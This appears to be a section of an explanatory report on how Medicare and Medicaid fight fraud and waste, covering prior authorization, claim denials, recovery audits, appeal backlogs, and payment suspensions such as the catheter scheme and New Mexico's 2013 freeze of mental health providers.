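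In the earlier formula for holds, the recovery share r would be about 1 percent here, counting the companies that nobody pursued. Becker's remedy of raising the penalty would not have helped much, because a company with no assets can't pay a larger fine. The model implies that even a civil suit against every fraudulent company would deter less than prior authorization. A bankrupt owner can still serve a prison sentence, which may be why criminal cases had some effect.

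Prior authorization reduces G instead. The paper estimates that it cuts revenue by roughly 70 percent, or $3.8 million for an average fraudulent company. This loss does not depend on catching anyone or collecting any money.

### Why these rides were easy to check in advance

Ambulance rides to dialysis suit prior authorization unusually well because a single approval covered many rides. Patients who used them took about 20 one-way rides a month, worth around $4,100 to the ambulance company at the average price. Each request cost the company at most about $30 in paperwork, or $90 per approved request. The same paperwork would be expensive relative to the price of a single doctor's visit.

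The rides were also predictable, because patients knew their treatment days in advance. The rule applied only from the fourth ride in a 30-day period, so a patient just out of hospital could start riding while the ambulance company collected the documents.

The medical requirement was also fairly concrete. Medicare treats patients as confined to bed if they cannot get up without help, cannot walk, and cannot sit in a chair or wheelchair. Other patients may qualify if their condition makes an ambulance necessary. That leaves room for judgment, but a doctor who knows the patient can usually document either case. In focus groups, doctors said that nursing staff generally filled in the forms and a doctor signed them.

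Finally, bad requests were common. If reviewers were right to refuse about two thirds of requests in the first year, the share of bad requests was far higher than the 15 percent in the earlier invented example. A check that finds bad requests this often can justify considerable inconvenience to the honest minority.

### When denials drive doctors away

Ordinary doctors' bills are a much less favourable case. *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, by Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, studied what happens when insurers refuse or dispute payment after a visit. It used insurers' electronic replies to more than 100,000 doctors, covering about 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015. Insurers initially refused at least part of the payment on 24 percent of Medicaid claims, 6.7 percent of Medicare claims and 4.1 percent of commercial claims.

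A doctor can correct a refused claim and resubmit it, or write off the money. The average Medicaid visit was worth only $102, and doctors gave up on about two thirds of the refused claims. The economists estimated the cost of resubmitting a claim by looking at when doctors thought it was worth trying. They added this cost to the money never collected and calculated that billing problems consumed 17.6 percent of the value of a Medicaid visit, compared with 4.7 percent for Medicare and 2.4 percent for commercial insurers.

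The losses exceeded 25 percent in Texas, Illinois and Pennsylvania but were below 10 percent in Colorado and Idaho. Dunn and colleagues used this variation to see whether billing trouble makes doctors turn Medicaid patients away. They made two narrower comparisons because doctors who want to treat poor patients may settle in particular places, which could skew a simple comparison of states.

The first analysis followed 8,182 doctors who moved from one state to another. Comparing each doctor before and after the move controls for lasting differences between doctors in skill or generosity. When billing losses in the new state were 10 percentage points higher, doctors became 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid patients, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.3 points. The second analysis compared doctors who worked in different states for the same medical group and therefore shared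 management and billing systems. A similar difference in losses reduced their acceptance of Medicaid patients by 1.5 points.

These effects are small, since about 80 percent of the doctors in the relevant group accepted Medicaid. But Medicaid's fees, which policymakers discuss far more, had effects of similar size. A typical difference in fees between states changed acceptance by 0.6 points in the first comparison and 2.2 in the second.

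The study also estimates that Medicaid could cut its fees by 10 percent and its denials by 20 percent, keep the same number of doctors, and save about $10 a visit. The denials it would cut are worth keeping only if they prevent at least that much fraud or waste per visit. The study didn't measure how much they prevent, so it can't show that Medicaid refuses too many claims, but it does show that refusals have a cost that a count of blocked payments would leave out.

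### When providers adapt to denials

Doctors can also respond to denials by investing in billing and merging into larger practices. League found this in *Administrative Burden and Consolidation in Health Care*, which studied changes to the regions that Medicare's payment contractors serve. When Medicare redrew a region, a provider could get a new contractor that denied more claims than the old one, for reasons unrelated to the provider's conduct.

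Merging makes sense because much of the cost of billing is fixed. A billing office with a budget of $100,000 a year costs $50,000 per doctor in a practice of two but $2,000 in a practice of fifty. League estimates that providers' responses cancelled out the entire saving that the additional denials should have produced. League also estimates that billing costs $89 billion a year in total. That figure comes from a model of how practices invest and is less certain than the direct comparison.

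An earlier summary of the same project, League's *Research Statement* (2022), reported that stricter contractors raised total health spending. The later version found only that the savings disappeared. The two versions differ on the size of the harm, but neither found that refusing more claims saved Medicare money.

Administrative costs may not fall if Medicare denies slightly fewer claims. *Administrative Fragmentation in Health Care* (League and Shi, 2025) examined a reform that combined Medicare's billing processes for different services. The reform modestly lowered denials but had no effect on spending or administrative costs. Providers that have already paid for a billing department may not shrink it when denials fall slightly.

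### Why the results differ

None of these studies tests an AI system. Trained clinical staff reviewed the ambulance requests, and the first check on doctors' bills was mostly conventional software applying payment and audit rules. The studies are evidence about where to place a check and what to check for, but they don't show how accurately an AI system would do the checking, including in Medicare's current trial of AI-assisted prior authorization.

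League, who co-wrote both the ambulance study and the contractor study, argues that paperwork can work well where unnecessary care is common, as it clearly was with dialysis rides. The refusals in Dunn and colleagues' data had much more varied causes. About 25 percent of Medicaid denials were for administrative reasons such as a missed deadline, 31 percent followed from the terms of the contract, and 24 percent concerned whether the patient's insurance covered the service. Only 16 percent were for insufficient information, the category that includes missing medical justification. This kind of filter mostly catches mistakes and disagreements, and a skilled fraudster can avoid many denials by filling in the forms correctly.

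The clarity of the test affects how providers respond to it. An ambulance company can lie about a patient's condition, but better billing can't make the patient bedridden. A doctor's office can often get a refused bill accepted by changing a code or adding a document. If the payer refuses bills for defects that providers can pay to fix, it should expect them to do so, and large practices to do it more cheaply than small ones.

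A refusal of prior authorization also comes earlier, before the ambulance company has spent fuel or crew time, so the company can decline the job. A doctor who learns of a denial after the visit has already done the work. On a $102 visit the doctor often loses the money for good, although the insurer may regard the denial as reversible because the doctor can resubmit the claim.

In all three studies, some providers left the market or joined larger businesses. Eliason and colleagues could interpret most of the departures favourably because they had checked what happened to patients. Dunn and colleagues measured whether doctors accepted Medicaid, but didn't track the health of patients who were turned away or test whether the doctors who refused them were wasteful. A payer that sees fewer providers after introducing a check can't tell from that alone whether it has reduced fraud or access to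 care.

The payer's budget also doesn't show the full cost of requiring approval before payment, because providers do most of the paperwork. In testimony for the Senate Budget Committee, Fiedler (2023) estimated the administrative cost of dealings between providers and payers at around half a trillion dollars a year, or 11 percent of US health spending. Consumers and taxpayers ultimately pay for it through higher prices and public programmes.

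## Audits after payment: Medicare's review of hospital stays

Medicare could recover little from the ambulance companies that abused dialysis rides, but hospitals stay in business and can repay what they owe. Medicare's largest audit programme depends on their ability to repay. Under it, private firms called recovery audit contractors look for errors in claims that Medicare has already paid, and they earn a share of the amounts they correct.

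*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024) studied how these audits affected hospitals and patients. The programme went national in 2009 but stayed small until 2011, when Medicare let the auditors challenge hospital admissions as unnecessary. Medicare generally pays a fixed amount for a given diagnosis however long the patient stays, so a one-day admission can be very profitable. Often the hospital could have treated the patient as an outpatient, which would have cost Medicare less. The auditors reclaimed $229 million in 2010 and $3.15 billion in 2012. At the programme's peak they audited 4 percent of admissions.

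Each firm began an audit by running its own algorithm over the claims to flag likely errors. In nearly all cases, a nurse or medical coder then asked the hospital for the patient's records and decided whether the payment was right. In 2011, 57 percent of these manual reviews found nothing wrong, 37 percent found an overpayment, and 6 percent found an underpayment. When the software flagged a proper claim, the hospital only had to send in the records, and it kept its money throughout the review.

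### Hospitals on either side of a boundary

Auditors go where they expect to find errors, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi instead relied on the fact that Medicare had divided the country among four audit firms along state lines. Some firms were much more aggressive than others. In 2011, auditors reviewed 1.44 percent of admissions at one Oklahoma hospital and an average of 5.42 percent at hospitals less than 100 miles away in Kansas, where a different firm was in charge.

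Shi followed 510 hospitals near these boundaries from 2007 to 2015 and compared each with its neighbours on the other side, before and after the 2011 expansion. Because an auditor might have singled out hospitals whose admissions were already falling, Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, which depends on the auditor and not on the hospital.

Hospitals admitted about 2 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012 for each extra percentage point of admissions audited in 2011. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6 percent, while longer stays hardly changed. The drop in admissions saved Medicare far more than the auditors reclaimed. Shi calculated the savings twice because in 2014 Medicare offered to return 68 percent of the disputed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals.

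| Effect per hospital by 2015 of one extra point in the audit rate | Medicare returns 68 percent of reclaimed money | Medicare keeps it all |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from deterred admissions | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Savings from reclaimed payments | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Cost of the audits to Medicare | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Savings per dollar spent | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings due to deterrence | 89% | 72% |

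An official who counted only the reclaimed money would put the audits' return at $2.60 to $8.20 per dollar spent. That count leaves out the bad claims that hospitals never submit because they expect an audit, as does the recovery share r in the earlier formula. This weakens the simple case for checking claims before payment, which rests on how much money pay and chase recovers. The finding does not show that audits are better, because refusing claims before payment presumably deters bad claims too, and Shi did not compare the two methods.

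The size of the savings is also less certain than it appears in the table. The estimated falls in total admissions for 2014 and 2015 are not distinguishable from zero, although the fall in short stays is clearer. Shi's estimate that the programme saved more than $9 billion between 2011 and 2015 assumes that hospitals everywhere responded like those near the boundaries.

Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this spending came from a jump in administrative costs in 2011 that faded within about a year, even though the audits continued. More heavily audited hospitals were more likely to install software that checks a patient's record against insurers' rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit. The brief rise in costs fits an upfront purchase like this better than it fits the continuing paperwork of answering auditors.

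### Patients on either side of midnight

Shi used Medicare's 2013 "Two Midnights" rule to test whether the patients who were no longer admitted had needed a hospital bed. Under the rule, auditors could no longer question the need for a hospital stay that spanned two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. Someone who reached the emergency department at 11 p.m. passed the second midnight after 25 hours, but someone who arrived at 1 a.m. needed 47. The later patient therefore faced a higher risk of an audit for a reason unrelated to health.

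The comparison covers about 1.25 million visits by Medicare patients who arrived at Florida emergency departments between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. After the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, relative to those who arrived before. They became 0.7 points more likely to keep the after-midnight patients for observation, which counts as outpatient care, and no more likely to send them home. Shi found no rise in the share who returned to a hospital within 30 days.

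That average is a weak test of harm. Only about 7 patients in 1,000 changed status, and the margin of error on return visits is about 4 in 1,000, so many of the affected patients could have come back without detectably changing the average. The results for patients of medium severity are more convincing. Their chance of admission fell by as much as 5 percentage points, or a quarter, and their return visits did not detectably rise either. The Florida records do not include deaths. A separate check using Medicare claims found no increase in deaths within 30 days, but Shi calls this result only suggestive because those claims identify emergency visits poorly.

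Return visits also don't measure whether the change cost patients money. Disputes over observation status went to court. A Medicare rule, *Appeal Rights for Certain Changes in Patient Status*, now lets some patients appeal if a hospital admits them and then reclassifies them as outpatients under observation.

The Florida hospitals were probably reacting more to the prospect of audits than to audits under way. According to GAO's *Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016), Medicare barred the recovery auditors from questioning the need for admissions between October 2013 and the end of 2015. In the meantime, Medicare's payment contractors reviewed only a limited number of claims at most hospitals, partly to teach the hospitals the new rule. But hospitals still had reason to be careful, because the auditors could normally review claims from the previous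 three years and Medicare had described the pause as temporary.

### Why the threat worked on hospitals

Few of the suspect ambulance companies faced a lawsuit, but hospitals could expect auditors every year. At the peak, auditors reclaimed about $1 million a year from the average hospital, which received $32 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care. Auditors also had less to prove than prosecutors, because they only had to show that a stay broke Medicare's rules, not that anyone had lied.

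But the risk on any single admission was small. If auditors examined 4 percent of admissions and found overpayments in 37 percent of those, a hospital had about a 1.5 percent chance of losing its payment for the average admission, and it faced no additional fine. The risk was higher for the short stays that auditors targeted, but a hospital knowingly padding its admissions might well have continued.

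Shi argues that many of the unnecessary admissions were not deliberate. Judging who needs a hospital bed is hard, and hospitals had little reason to get better at it while Medicare paid them either way. The timing supports this explanation. Admissions fell gradually over two years, as they would if hospitals were training staff and installing software. When the government cracks down on fraud, spending tends to drop almost at once.

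If Shi is right, the audits worked because they gave organisations that expected to stay in business a reason to correct their own mistakes. A company that plans to collect payments for six months and then disappear has no such reason to invest in better admission software.

### When the money takes years to come back

A hospital can appeal an auditor's finding and may keep the payment through the first two levels of appeal, which Medicare's contractors decide. Medicare then takes the money back before the third level, where an administrative law judge holds the first full hearing and has 90 days by law to decide. If the hospital wins, Medicare must return any money it has taken.

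For years the system roughly kept to its deadlines. After the audits expanded, appeals to the judges rose from 59,600 in fiscal 2011 to more than 384,000 in fiscal 2013, according to a federal appeals court opinion, *American Hospital Association, et al v. Sylvia Burwell* (Tatel, 2016). The judges could decide about 72,000 a year. By July 2014 more than 800,000 appeals were waiting. The government said that 46 percent of the pending appeals came from the audit programme, and it also blamed growing use of Medicare and providers who appealed almost every denial.

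PBS reported that an appeal took an average of 121 days in fiscal 2011. By July 2016 the average was 935 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Hospital Association, et al. v. Sylvia M. Burwell* (2016). If a judge was late in deciding an appeal, the hospital could take it to the next level, but the board there almost never held hearings, so the hospital would have given up its best chance to present evidence.

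The two sides disagreed about how often the auditors were wrong. The government said that hospitals had challenged and overturned only 7 percent of the overpayment findings in 2012 and 9.3 percent in 2013. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, a trade group that was suing the government, hospitals said they had appealed 52 percent of the auditors' denials and won 66 percent of the completed appeals. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the government counted successful appeals as a share of all findings, while the hospitals counted them as a share of completed appeals. The government's figures probably also missed many successful appeals that were still in the queue. Tatel noted that the survey's respondents were self-selected, but the government's lawyer conceded that 43 percent of all appeals to the judges, including those unrelated to the audits, succeeded.

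Medicare pays interest when it returns reclaimed money, but this compensates a hospital for only part of the wait. Baxter Regional Medical Center, an Arkansas hospital that got 65 percent of its revenue from Medicare, told the court that with its money tied up in appeals, it struggled to replace intensive-care beds and a 20-year-old heart catheterisation lab, and was patching the roof over its surgery department instead of replacing it. An association of rehabilitation hospitals reported that at least one hospital avoided admitting certain patients who seemed likely to attract an audit, even if its staff thought they qualified. Both accounts come from parties with an interest in the case, but the government did not dispute them. Shi's test could not have detected the avoided rehabilitation admissions, because the Florida patients it covered had come to emergency departments.

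The American Hospital Association and three hospital groups sued in May 2014 to make the government meet its deadlines. The trial court at first left the problem to Congress and the agency, but in February 2016 the appeals court told it to reconsider. In November 2018, the trial judge ordered the health department to clear 426,594 appeals in yearly stages by the end of fiscal 2022, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS still ahead of schedule to reduce appeals backlog*.

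The queue shrank because new appeals fell from 240,360 in fiscal 2015 to about 44,000 in fiscal 2019, as JD Supra reported, and because Congress paid for 170 teams led by judges to decide them. The average case still took four years in mid-2020. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog* reports that only 663 late appeals remained by the end of March 2023, nearly nine years after the hospitals sued. Unlike in the earlier invented queue, there were too few judges to correct the reviewers' mistakes, and hospitals went years without payments that Medicare could legally return in full.

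### Auditors who earn a share

The law requires Medicare to pay these auditors out of the overpayments they recover, and their fees were generally between 9 and 17.5 percent of that money. Paying them this way let Medicare review more claims without a larger budget, but it also gave the auditors a reason to look for expensive errors instead of common ones. GAO found that 78 percent of their reviews in 2013 were of inpatient claims, which accounted for only about 30 percent of Medicare's improper payments. Reviews after payment found an average of $3,085 in errors per inpatient claim and $308 per doctor's claim. Medical equipment had an estimated improper payment rate of 66 percent but received 3 percent of the reviews.

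An auditor had to return its fee if a hospital won on appeal, which should have discouraged weak findings. But appeals took years, and the auditor could keep the fee in the meantime and never had to compensate the hospital for being wrong. Medicare later changed the contracts so that auditors are paid only after a finding survives the second level of appeal or the deadline to request that appeal passes. It also required auditors to let hospitals discuss a finding before Medicare reclaims the money. In its current trial of AI in prior authorization, Medicare also pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they avert.

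The audit programme is now much smaller. MedPAC reports that Medicare chooses the audit topics, mostly narrow billing questions such as the use of multidose drug vials, and that the auditors identified $227.8 million in savings in fiscal 2024.

### The same auditors before payment

From 2012 to 2014 Medicare also tried having the recovery auditors check claims before it paid them. The trial covered certain hospital admissions and some expensive courses of therapy in 11 states. Since there was no recovered money to share, Medicare used a special legal power to pay the auditors a percentage of the amounts they denied. They did about 303,000 of these reviews in 2013 and 2014, which made up 15 percent of their work.

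Medicare officials and the auditors told GAO that the trial was a success, but GAO's report does not measure how accurate the denials were or how hospitals changed their behaviour. GAO compared the two kinds of review more broadly using contractors' data and interviews with officials, auditors and ten provider organisations. The providers said that both kinds involved much the same work, since they had already treated the patient and had to send similar records. The main differences were who held the money and for how long.

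| | Review before payment | Review after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money during the first two appeals | Medicare | The provider |
| Interest if the provider wins at a later level | None | Paid for the time Medicare held the money |
| Chance to discuss a recovery auditor's finding | None | Available |
| Money Medicare may fail to collect | None | About 6 to 9 percent of overpayments found |

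For a provider with a legitimate claim, a refusal before payment was therefore harder to reverse than an audit afterwards. The provider went without the money through every level of appeal and got no interest at the end. Because reviewers had only 30 days to decide after receiving the records, the provider also lost the chance to discuss the claim with the auditor. Such discussions had persuaded some auditors to withdraw their findings.

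GAO still favoured review before payment, because it prevents losses that Medicare can't collect and avoids the work of sending demands and managing repayment plans. An earlier study of overpayments found by all kinds of claim reviewers in fiscal 2007 to 2010 put the uncollected share at 6 to 9 percent. By contrast, Medicare fails to collect most debts from suspected fraud. For ordinary errors by providers that stay in business, checking claims before payment saves modestly more money than checking them afterward.

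GAO could not show that reviewing claims before payment was cheaper overall. Medicare's payment contractors did about 3 million of these reviews in 2013 and 2014, but they calculated the savings in three different ways. Two of them counted the full amount that providers had billed, which one contractor said could be three or four times what Medicare allows. GAO still recommended that Medicare ask Congress for permanent authority to have the recovery auditors review claims before payment. The health department declined, saying that other contractors already did such reviews and that it was expanding prior authorization.

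## Suspended payments: the catheter scheme and the New Mexico freeze

Auditors and claim reviewers deal with claims one at a time, but a payment suspension can stop all of a provider's income from Medicare or Medicaid while investigators decide whether any of its claims were fraudulent. In 2023 and 2024, Medicare used suspensions to keep more than $4 billion from companies that were billing for urinary catheters nobody had received. Ten years earlier, New Mexico froze payments to 15 mental health providers, and the state's attorney general later cleared all of them of fraud.

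### How a suspension works

Medicare can suspend payments if it has reliable information that it is overpaying a provider, or if there is a "credible allegation of fraud". Under the federal rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the allegation can come from any source, including audits, "claims data mining", and hotline tips that further evidence supports. It counts as credible if it has "indicia of reliability" (signs that it can be trusted), which is far less than a prosecutor would have to prove in court. A pattern found by software can therefore lead to a suspension, although CMS must consult the health department's inspector general before it suspends anyone for suspected fraud.

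Providers often learn of a suspension only after it has begun. In a model letter, CMS explains that warning them earlier would put more money at risk. Providers can keep treating patients and submitting claims, which Medicare processes as usual. The approved amounts build up in an escrow or "suspense" account until the case is over, according to Lerman's *Providers Guide to Medicare Payment Suspensions* (2021).

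In the meantime the provider can send a written rebuttal, and CMS or its contractor has 15 days to answer with specific findings. The provider can't appeal that answer. Few suspended providers send rebuttals and few rebuttals succeed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Fraud charge can lead to suspension of Medicare payments*, an early account of the rules that draws on two lawyers.

A suspension over a possible overpayment can last up to 180 days, and CMS can extend it once by another 180. Those limits don't apply to suspected fraud, for which Medicare and Medicaid have different rules.

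| Suspected fraud | Medicare | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to suspend | CMS may suspend payments | The state must, unless it finds good cause not to |
| Notice | CMS decides whether to warn the provider first | Within 5 days of the suspension, or up to 90 if law enforcement asks for a delay |
| Regular check | Every 180 days | Every quarter |
| Time limit | 18 months, with exceptions | None while the investigation or a court case continues |
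| Appeal | None | Only where state law provides one |

Medicare can suspend payments for more than 18 months if the inspector general is considering penalties, or if the Justice Department asks for more time because it expects to bring a case. HHS-OIG notes that a Medicaid suspension can last throughout an investigation and any prosecution. If law enforcement declines the case, the state must normally start paying again.

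States must verify an allegation before they act on it, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Medicaid Payment Suspension Fact Sheet*. To protect patients, the Medicaid rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets a state keep paying a provider that is a community's only source of an essential specialised service, or one that treats many Medicaid patients in an area short of medical care. A state may also suspend only part of the payments, for example when the allegation concerns a single type of claim. Medicare has a narrower exception for cases where losing access to care would endanger patients' lives or health.

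### Catheters that nobody received

In early 2023 CMS noticed a steep rise in catheter bills from 15 medical supply companies that had recently changed owners. CMS's *Urinary Catheter Case Study* reports that patients' calls to Medicare's helpline were among the early warnings. Investigators found that the patients had neither needed nor received catheters, and that no doctor had ordered them.

CMS and its contractors use various models to find patterns like this. According to GAO, some look for sudden spikes in billing or compare a provider with its peers, and others flag impossible claims, such as more than 24 hours of care in one day. Some use machine learning, but none use generative AI. Investigators use the results as leads. Since 2023, CMS and some contractors have run models earlier in claims processing so that investigators can see a spike before Medicare pays the claims.

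HME News' *OIG investigates catheter billing* describes an audit in which the inspector general counted 125,426 claims in 2023 for curved-tip catheters for women, who rarely need that type. There were 2,753 such claims in an earlier period of about a year.

CMS suspended payments to the 15 companies and says it stopped over 99 percent of the money, or more than $4.2 billion by July 2024. It then expelled all 15 from Medicare and gave new identification numbers to the patients whose numbers the companies had used. CMS says no legitimate supplier was affected. Although CMS was assessing its own work, the claim is plausible because the suspensions covered so few companies and investigators had found that none of them were delivering the catheters.

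The Justice Department later brought charges over a larger scheme. CMS's announcement of the charges, *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), alleges that a foreign criminal organisation used front owners to buy dozens of American supply companies, stole the identities of more than a million people, and billed Medicare $10.6 billion for catheters and other equipment. Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion of that, but only about $41 million was paid, and the other $4.41 billion was in escrow.

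The same announcement shows how badly pay and chase would have worked. The companies did receive $41 million from Medicare and about $900 million from other insurers, and by June 2025 law enforcement had seized $27.7 million, about 3 percent of the total. If Medicare had paid the $4.41 billion and recovered the same share, it would have lost nearly $4.3 billion. The government may seize more as the cases continue, but some of the money had already gone into cryptocurrency and shell companies abroad.

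### The insurers that kept paying

The $900 million came from supplementary insurers. Medicare pays 80 percent of the price of medical equipment, and most patients have private insurance or Medicaid to cover the rest. Because Medicare fully processes a suspended provider's claims, the catheter claims appeared as approved in the system that connects Medicare with these insurers. Until December 2025, CMS generally didn't tell the insurers which providers it had suspended, so some insurers paid their share of bills that Medicare was not paying.

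Estimates of the loss vary widely. Insurers told GAO that private plans may have paid the 15 companies tens of millions of dollars, and GAO found at least $196,000 in Medicaid payments. The Justice Department's figure covers dozens of companies and other kinds of equipment, which may explain some of the difference. If the $4.45 billion was Medicare's 80 percent share, the remaining 20 percent came to about $1.1 billion, and insurers paid roughly four fifths of that.

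Some insurers spotted the scheme themselves and avoided losses. Others had little choice, because CMS says insurers selling standard supplementary plans must pay based on the information Medicare sends them. Medicare could still release or keep its own money, but outsiders had already acted on its approvals, which violates one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for undoing an action.

CMS told GAO that it had kept the suspensions private partly because of concerns about due process and providers' privacy. Those concerns were reasonable, because if Medicare tells every insurer about an unproven allegation, an honest provider may lose the rest of its income, and a later correction may not reach everyone who heard the accusation. But the secrecy also did harm, and The Spokesman-Review reports that lawmakers were angry that the alleged fraud had not been made public for more than a year.

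CMS now plans to send insurers a monthly list of suspended providers, but an insurer can't refuse payment solely because a provider is on the list. CMS can also put a suspended provider on prepayment review, which protects insurers because Medicare doesn't approve a claim until someone has checked the records.

The fake bills also threatened the bonuses that some groups of doctors and hospitals earn for keeping their patients' costs down, because the catheters could have counted toward those costs. CMS had to change its rules in 2024 to leave the catheters out.

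### What the savings figures measure

GAO published CMS's estimates of how much its contractors' fraud cases saved in fiscal 2022 to 2024.

| Action | Providers or referrals | Payments "prevented" | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment claim reviews | 1,163 | $27 million | Claims refused |
| Automated denials | 26,819 | $132 million | Claims refused |
| Recovery of overpayments | 6,825 | $652 million | Overpayments recovered |
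| Payment suspensions | 1,160 | $2,579 million | Projection |
| Revocations and deactivations | 569 | $7,962 million | Projection |
| Referrals to law enforcement | 709 | $554 million | Estimate of what courts may order |
| Total | | $11,906 million | |

Revocation expels a provider from Medicare, and deactivation pauses its right to bill. Some providers in the first three rows appear more than once because CMS counted them in more than one year.

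About 93 percent of the total consists of projections or of judgments that courts may never issue. A projection is an estimate of what Medicare would have paid if CMS had not acted, which nobody can observe. Suppose a fake supplier bills $10 million in its first month and would have disappeared after three months with $30 million. An analyst who assumes it would have billed at the same rate for a year will report $120 million in savings. Projections are therefore especially unreliable for bust-out schemes, where the companies soon disappear.

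If CMS expels an honest clinic, it can count the money the clinic would have earned as a prevented payment, so the mistake appears as savings. The table has no line for providers that investigators later cleared, or for what the actions cost them. CMS does avoid counting the same money twice, and the inspector general certified some of its earlier estimates, but GAO did not independently corroborate those estimates.

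The catheter scheme also makes the table understate the effect of suspensions relative to revocations. Around $7 billion of the three-year total came from revocations in fiscal 2024, most of it linked to the catheter companies. CMS credited much of the catheter money to revocations, even though suspensions had stopped the payments first.

CMS did not link that $7 billion to its Fraud Prevention System either, although the system had contributed to about 40 percent of the contractors' cases. The table therefore doesn't show that Medicare's main fraud model was responsible for the program's largest success. Other software may have helped, since the contractors run their own models and the Justice Department credited its own data analysts.

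More recent claims need similar care. In July 2026 CMS (2026) announced that a new Medicaid team had produced "fifty providers and $203 million in just 88 days". The breakdown in RISE Health's *CMS Medicaid fraud war room stops $203 million in improper payments* shows that this figure is largely what Medicaid had already paid the suspected providers since January 2025, so it is a poor measure of how much the team stopped. CMS (2026) has also claimed that preventing Medicare fraud saved $42 billion in fiscal 2025, about five times the total that GAO reported for fiscal 2024.

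### Faster suspensions

In March 2025 CMS brought data analysts, investigators, lawyers and law enforcement together in a Fraud Defense Operations Center to decide cases sooner. CMS's *Crushing Fraud through the Fraud War Room* (2026) gives the example of a supplier that billed more than $24 million in one day for braces and similar devices. The centre suspended the supplier's payments two days later and had stopped $86 million by the time of the report. In its first year the centre suspended 453 providers and more than $2.1 billion in payments, including $1.9 billion for medical equipment.

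These results don't show how often the centre is right. According to *Crushing Fraud*, CMS's annual report for 2025, the centre suspended 249 providers that year, and CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them. The other 122 may still have been under investigation, or some may have been innocent. The revocations don't independently confirm that the suspensions were right, because CMS makes both decisions.

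If the $4.41 billion from the catheter case was still in escrow at the end of 2025, it made up more than three quarters of the $5.7 billion that CMS had on hold.

CMS also seems to be suspending more small providers. CMS's *Crushing Fraud* (2026) lists $187 million in suspended payments across 327 providers and suppliers in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 303 suspensions in all of fiscal 2024. The 2026 suspensions averaged about $570,000 each, while the centre's suspensions in 2025 averaged more than $7 million. Some of the difference arises because money has had little time to build up in the new escrow accounts.

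Nelson and Beades (2026), lawyers who represent providers, complain in *Medicare Payment Suspensions Are Reshaping Provider Risk in 2026* that suspensions have become routine and rest on analytics and gaps in paperwork instead of proven fraud. The law has never required proven fraud, but CMS will probably suspend more honest providers if it moves from obvious fakes to cases with weaker evidence. In February 2026 CMS asked the public whether changing its rules, including those on suspensions, would help it stop fraud faster.

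### New Mexico's 15 providers

In June 2013, New Mexico Governor Susana Martinez's administration froze Medicaid payments to 15 organisations that treated mental illness and addiction. The consulting firm Public Consulting Group had audited them, and the state alleged $36 million in overbilling. No AI was involved. RACmonitor's *Undue Process*, a trade column by a critic of such auditors, says the 15 organisations provided 87.5 percent of these services in the state.

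When Hector Balderas became attorney general in 2015, 12 of the 15 investigations were still pending. He cleared the last two providers in April 2016, almost three years after the freeze. *Attorney General Balderas Clears Final Two Behavioral Health Providers* (New Mexico Attorney General's Office, 2016) reports no evidence of fraud at any of the 15 providers and about $1.16 million in overbilling, 3 percent of the amount alleged.

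By then many of the providers had closed or cut most of their services. The Associated Press (2019) reported that one of them, formerly called Easter Seals El Mirador, had shrunk from 650 employees to about 200. It had stopped treating children and adolescents with severe emotional problems and closed its special classrooms in two towns. Its chief executive didn't know whether those services would return.

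The state had brought in five Arizona firms to take over the work, under contracts worth more than $17 million. At least three of them later left, and NM Political Report's *State settles with five more behavioral health providers over 2013 funding freeze* describes the departure of the third, Agave Health. Four members of Congress said in a joint statement that the freeze had eliminated hundreds of jobs and wasted $28.8 million in public money (Office of Sen. Tom Udall, *Udall, Heinrich, Luján, Lujan Grisham React to AG Clearing Final Two Behavioral*, 2016).

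Ten of the providers sued, and all ten cases ended in settlements in 2019.

- The state paid three providers nearly $2.7 million in July, and they agreed to pay back about $191,000, according to Dinelli (2019), in *Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham Announces More Behavioral Health Provider Settlements*.
- Two more received over $1.9 million and over $173,000, as another Associated Press (2019) story reported in August.
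- The last five shared $10 million in December.

The compensation totalled about $14.8 million, nearly 13 times the overbilling the attorney general had found, but it came too late to restore what the providers had lost. The chief executive of the former Easter Seals organisation said its share represented what it had spent over six years defending itself and staying in business.

According to the December agreement, the state froze the payments without any credible allegations of fraud. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Michelle Lujan Grisham, the governor whose administration signed the agreement, had signed the critical statement from Congress in 2016. Neither side admitted fault in the July settlements (New Mexico Human Services Department, 2019). The attorney general's investigation is better evidence because it covered the audit's allegations against each provider.

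### Why suspension worked in one case and not the other

The evidence was much stronger in the catheter case than in New Mexico. Investigators could ask patients whether they had received any catheters and doctors whether they had ordered them. New Mexico relied heavily on an audit that estimated a large amount of overbilling, which can result from honest mistakes. An independent check of some of the disputed bills before the freeze might have shown that the estimate was about thirty times too high.

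The two groups also differed in what they provided. Stopping a fake supplier's income does not hurt patients, so the harm of delay (d in the earlier formula) is close to zero. The New Mexico organisations were treating people who had few other places to go. The Medicaid rule's exceptions for essential services and underserved areas seem to apply to at least some of them, and the state could have suspended only part of their payments. The state tried to protect patients by hiring replacements, but a new firm cannot quickly rebuild a local network of clinics and staff.

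A working provider also needs cash to survive an investigation. Suppose a clinic spends $1 million a month, earns the same amount from Medicaid and has $1.5 million in savings. If the state suspends all payments, the clinic runs out of money in six weeks. If the state keeps paying half of its claims, the savings last three months. Medicare's first required review, after 180 days, would come too late in either case.

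A fraudulent supplier usually has no such costs to cover, and it may move on. Contractors told GAO that fraudsters switch to other services or regions after investigators catch a scheme. Medicare therefore has good reason to act quickly, and the operations centre's two-day suspension shows that it can.

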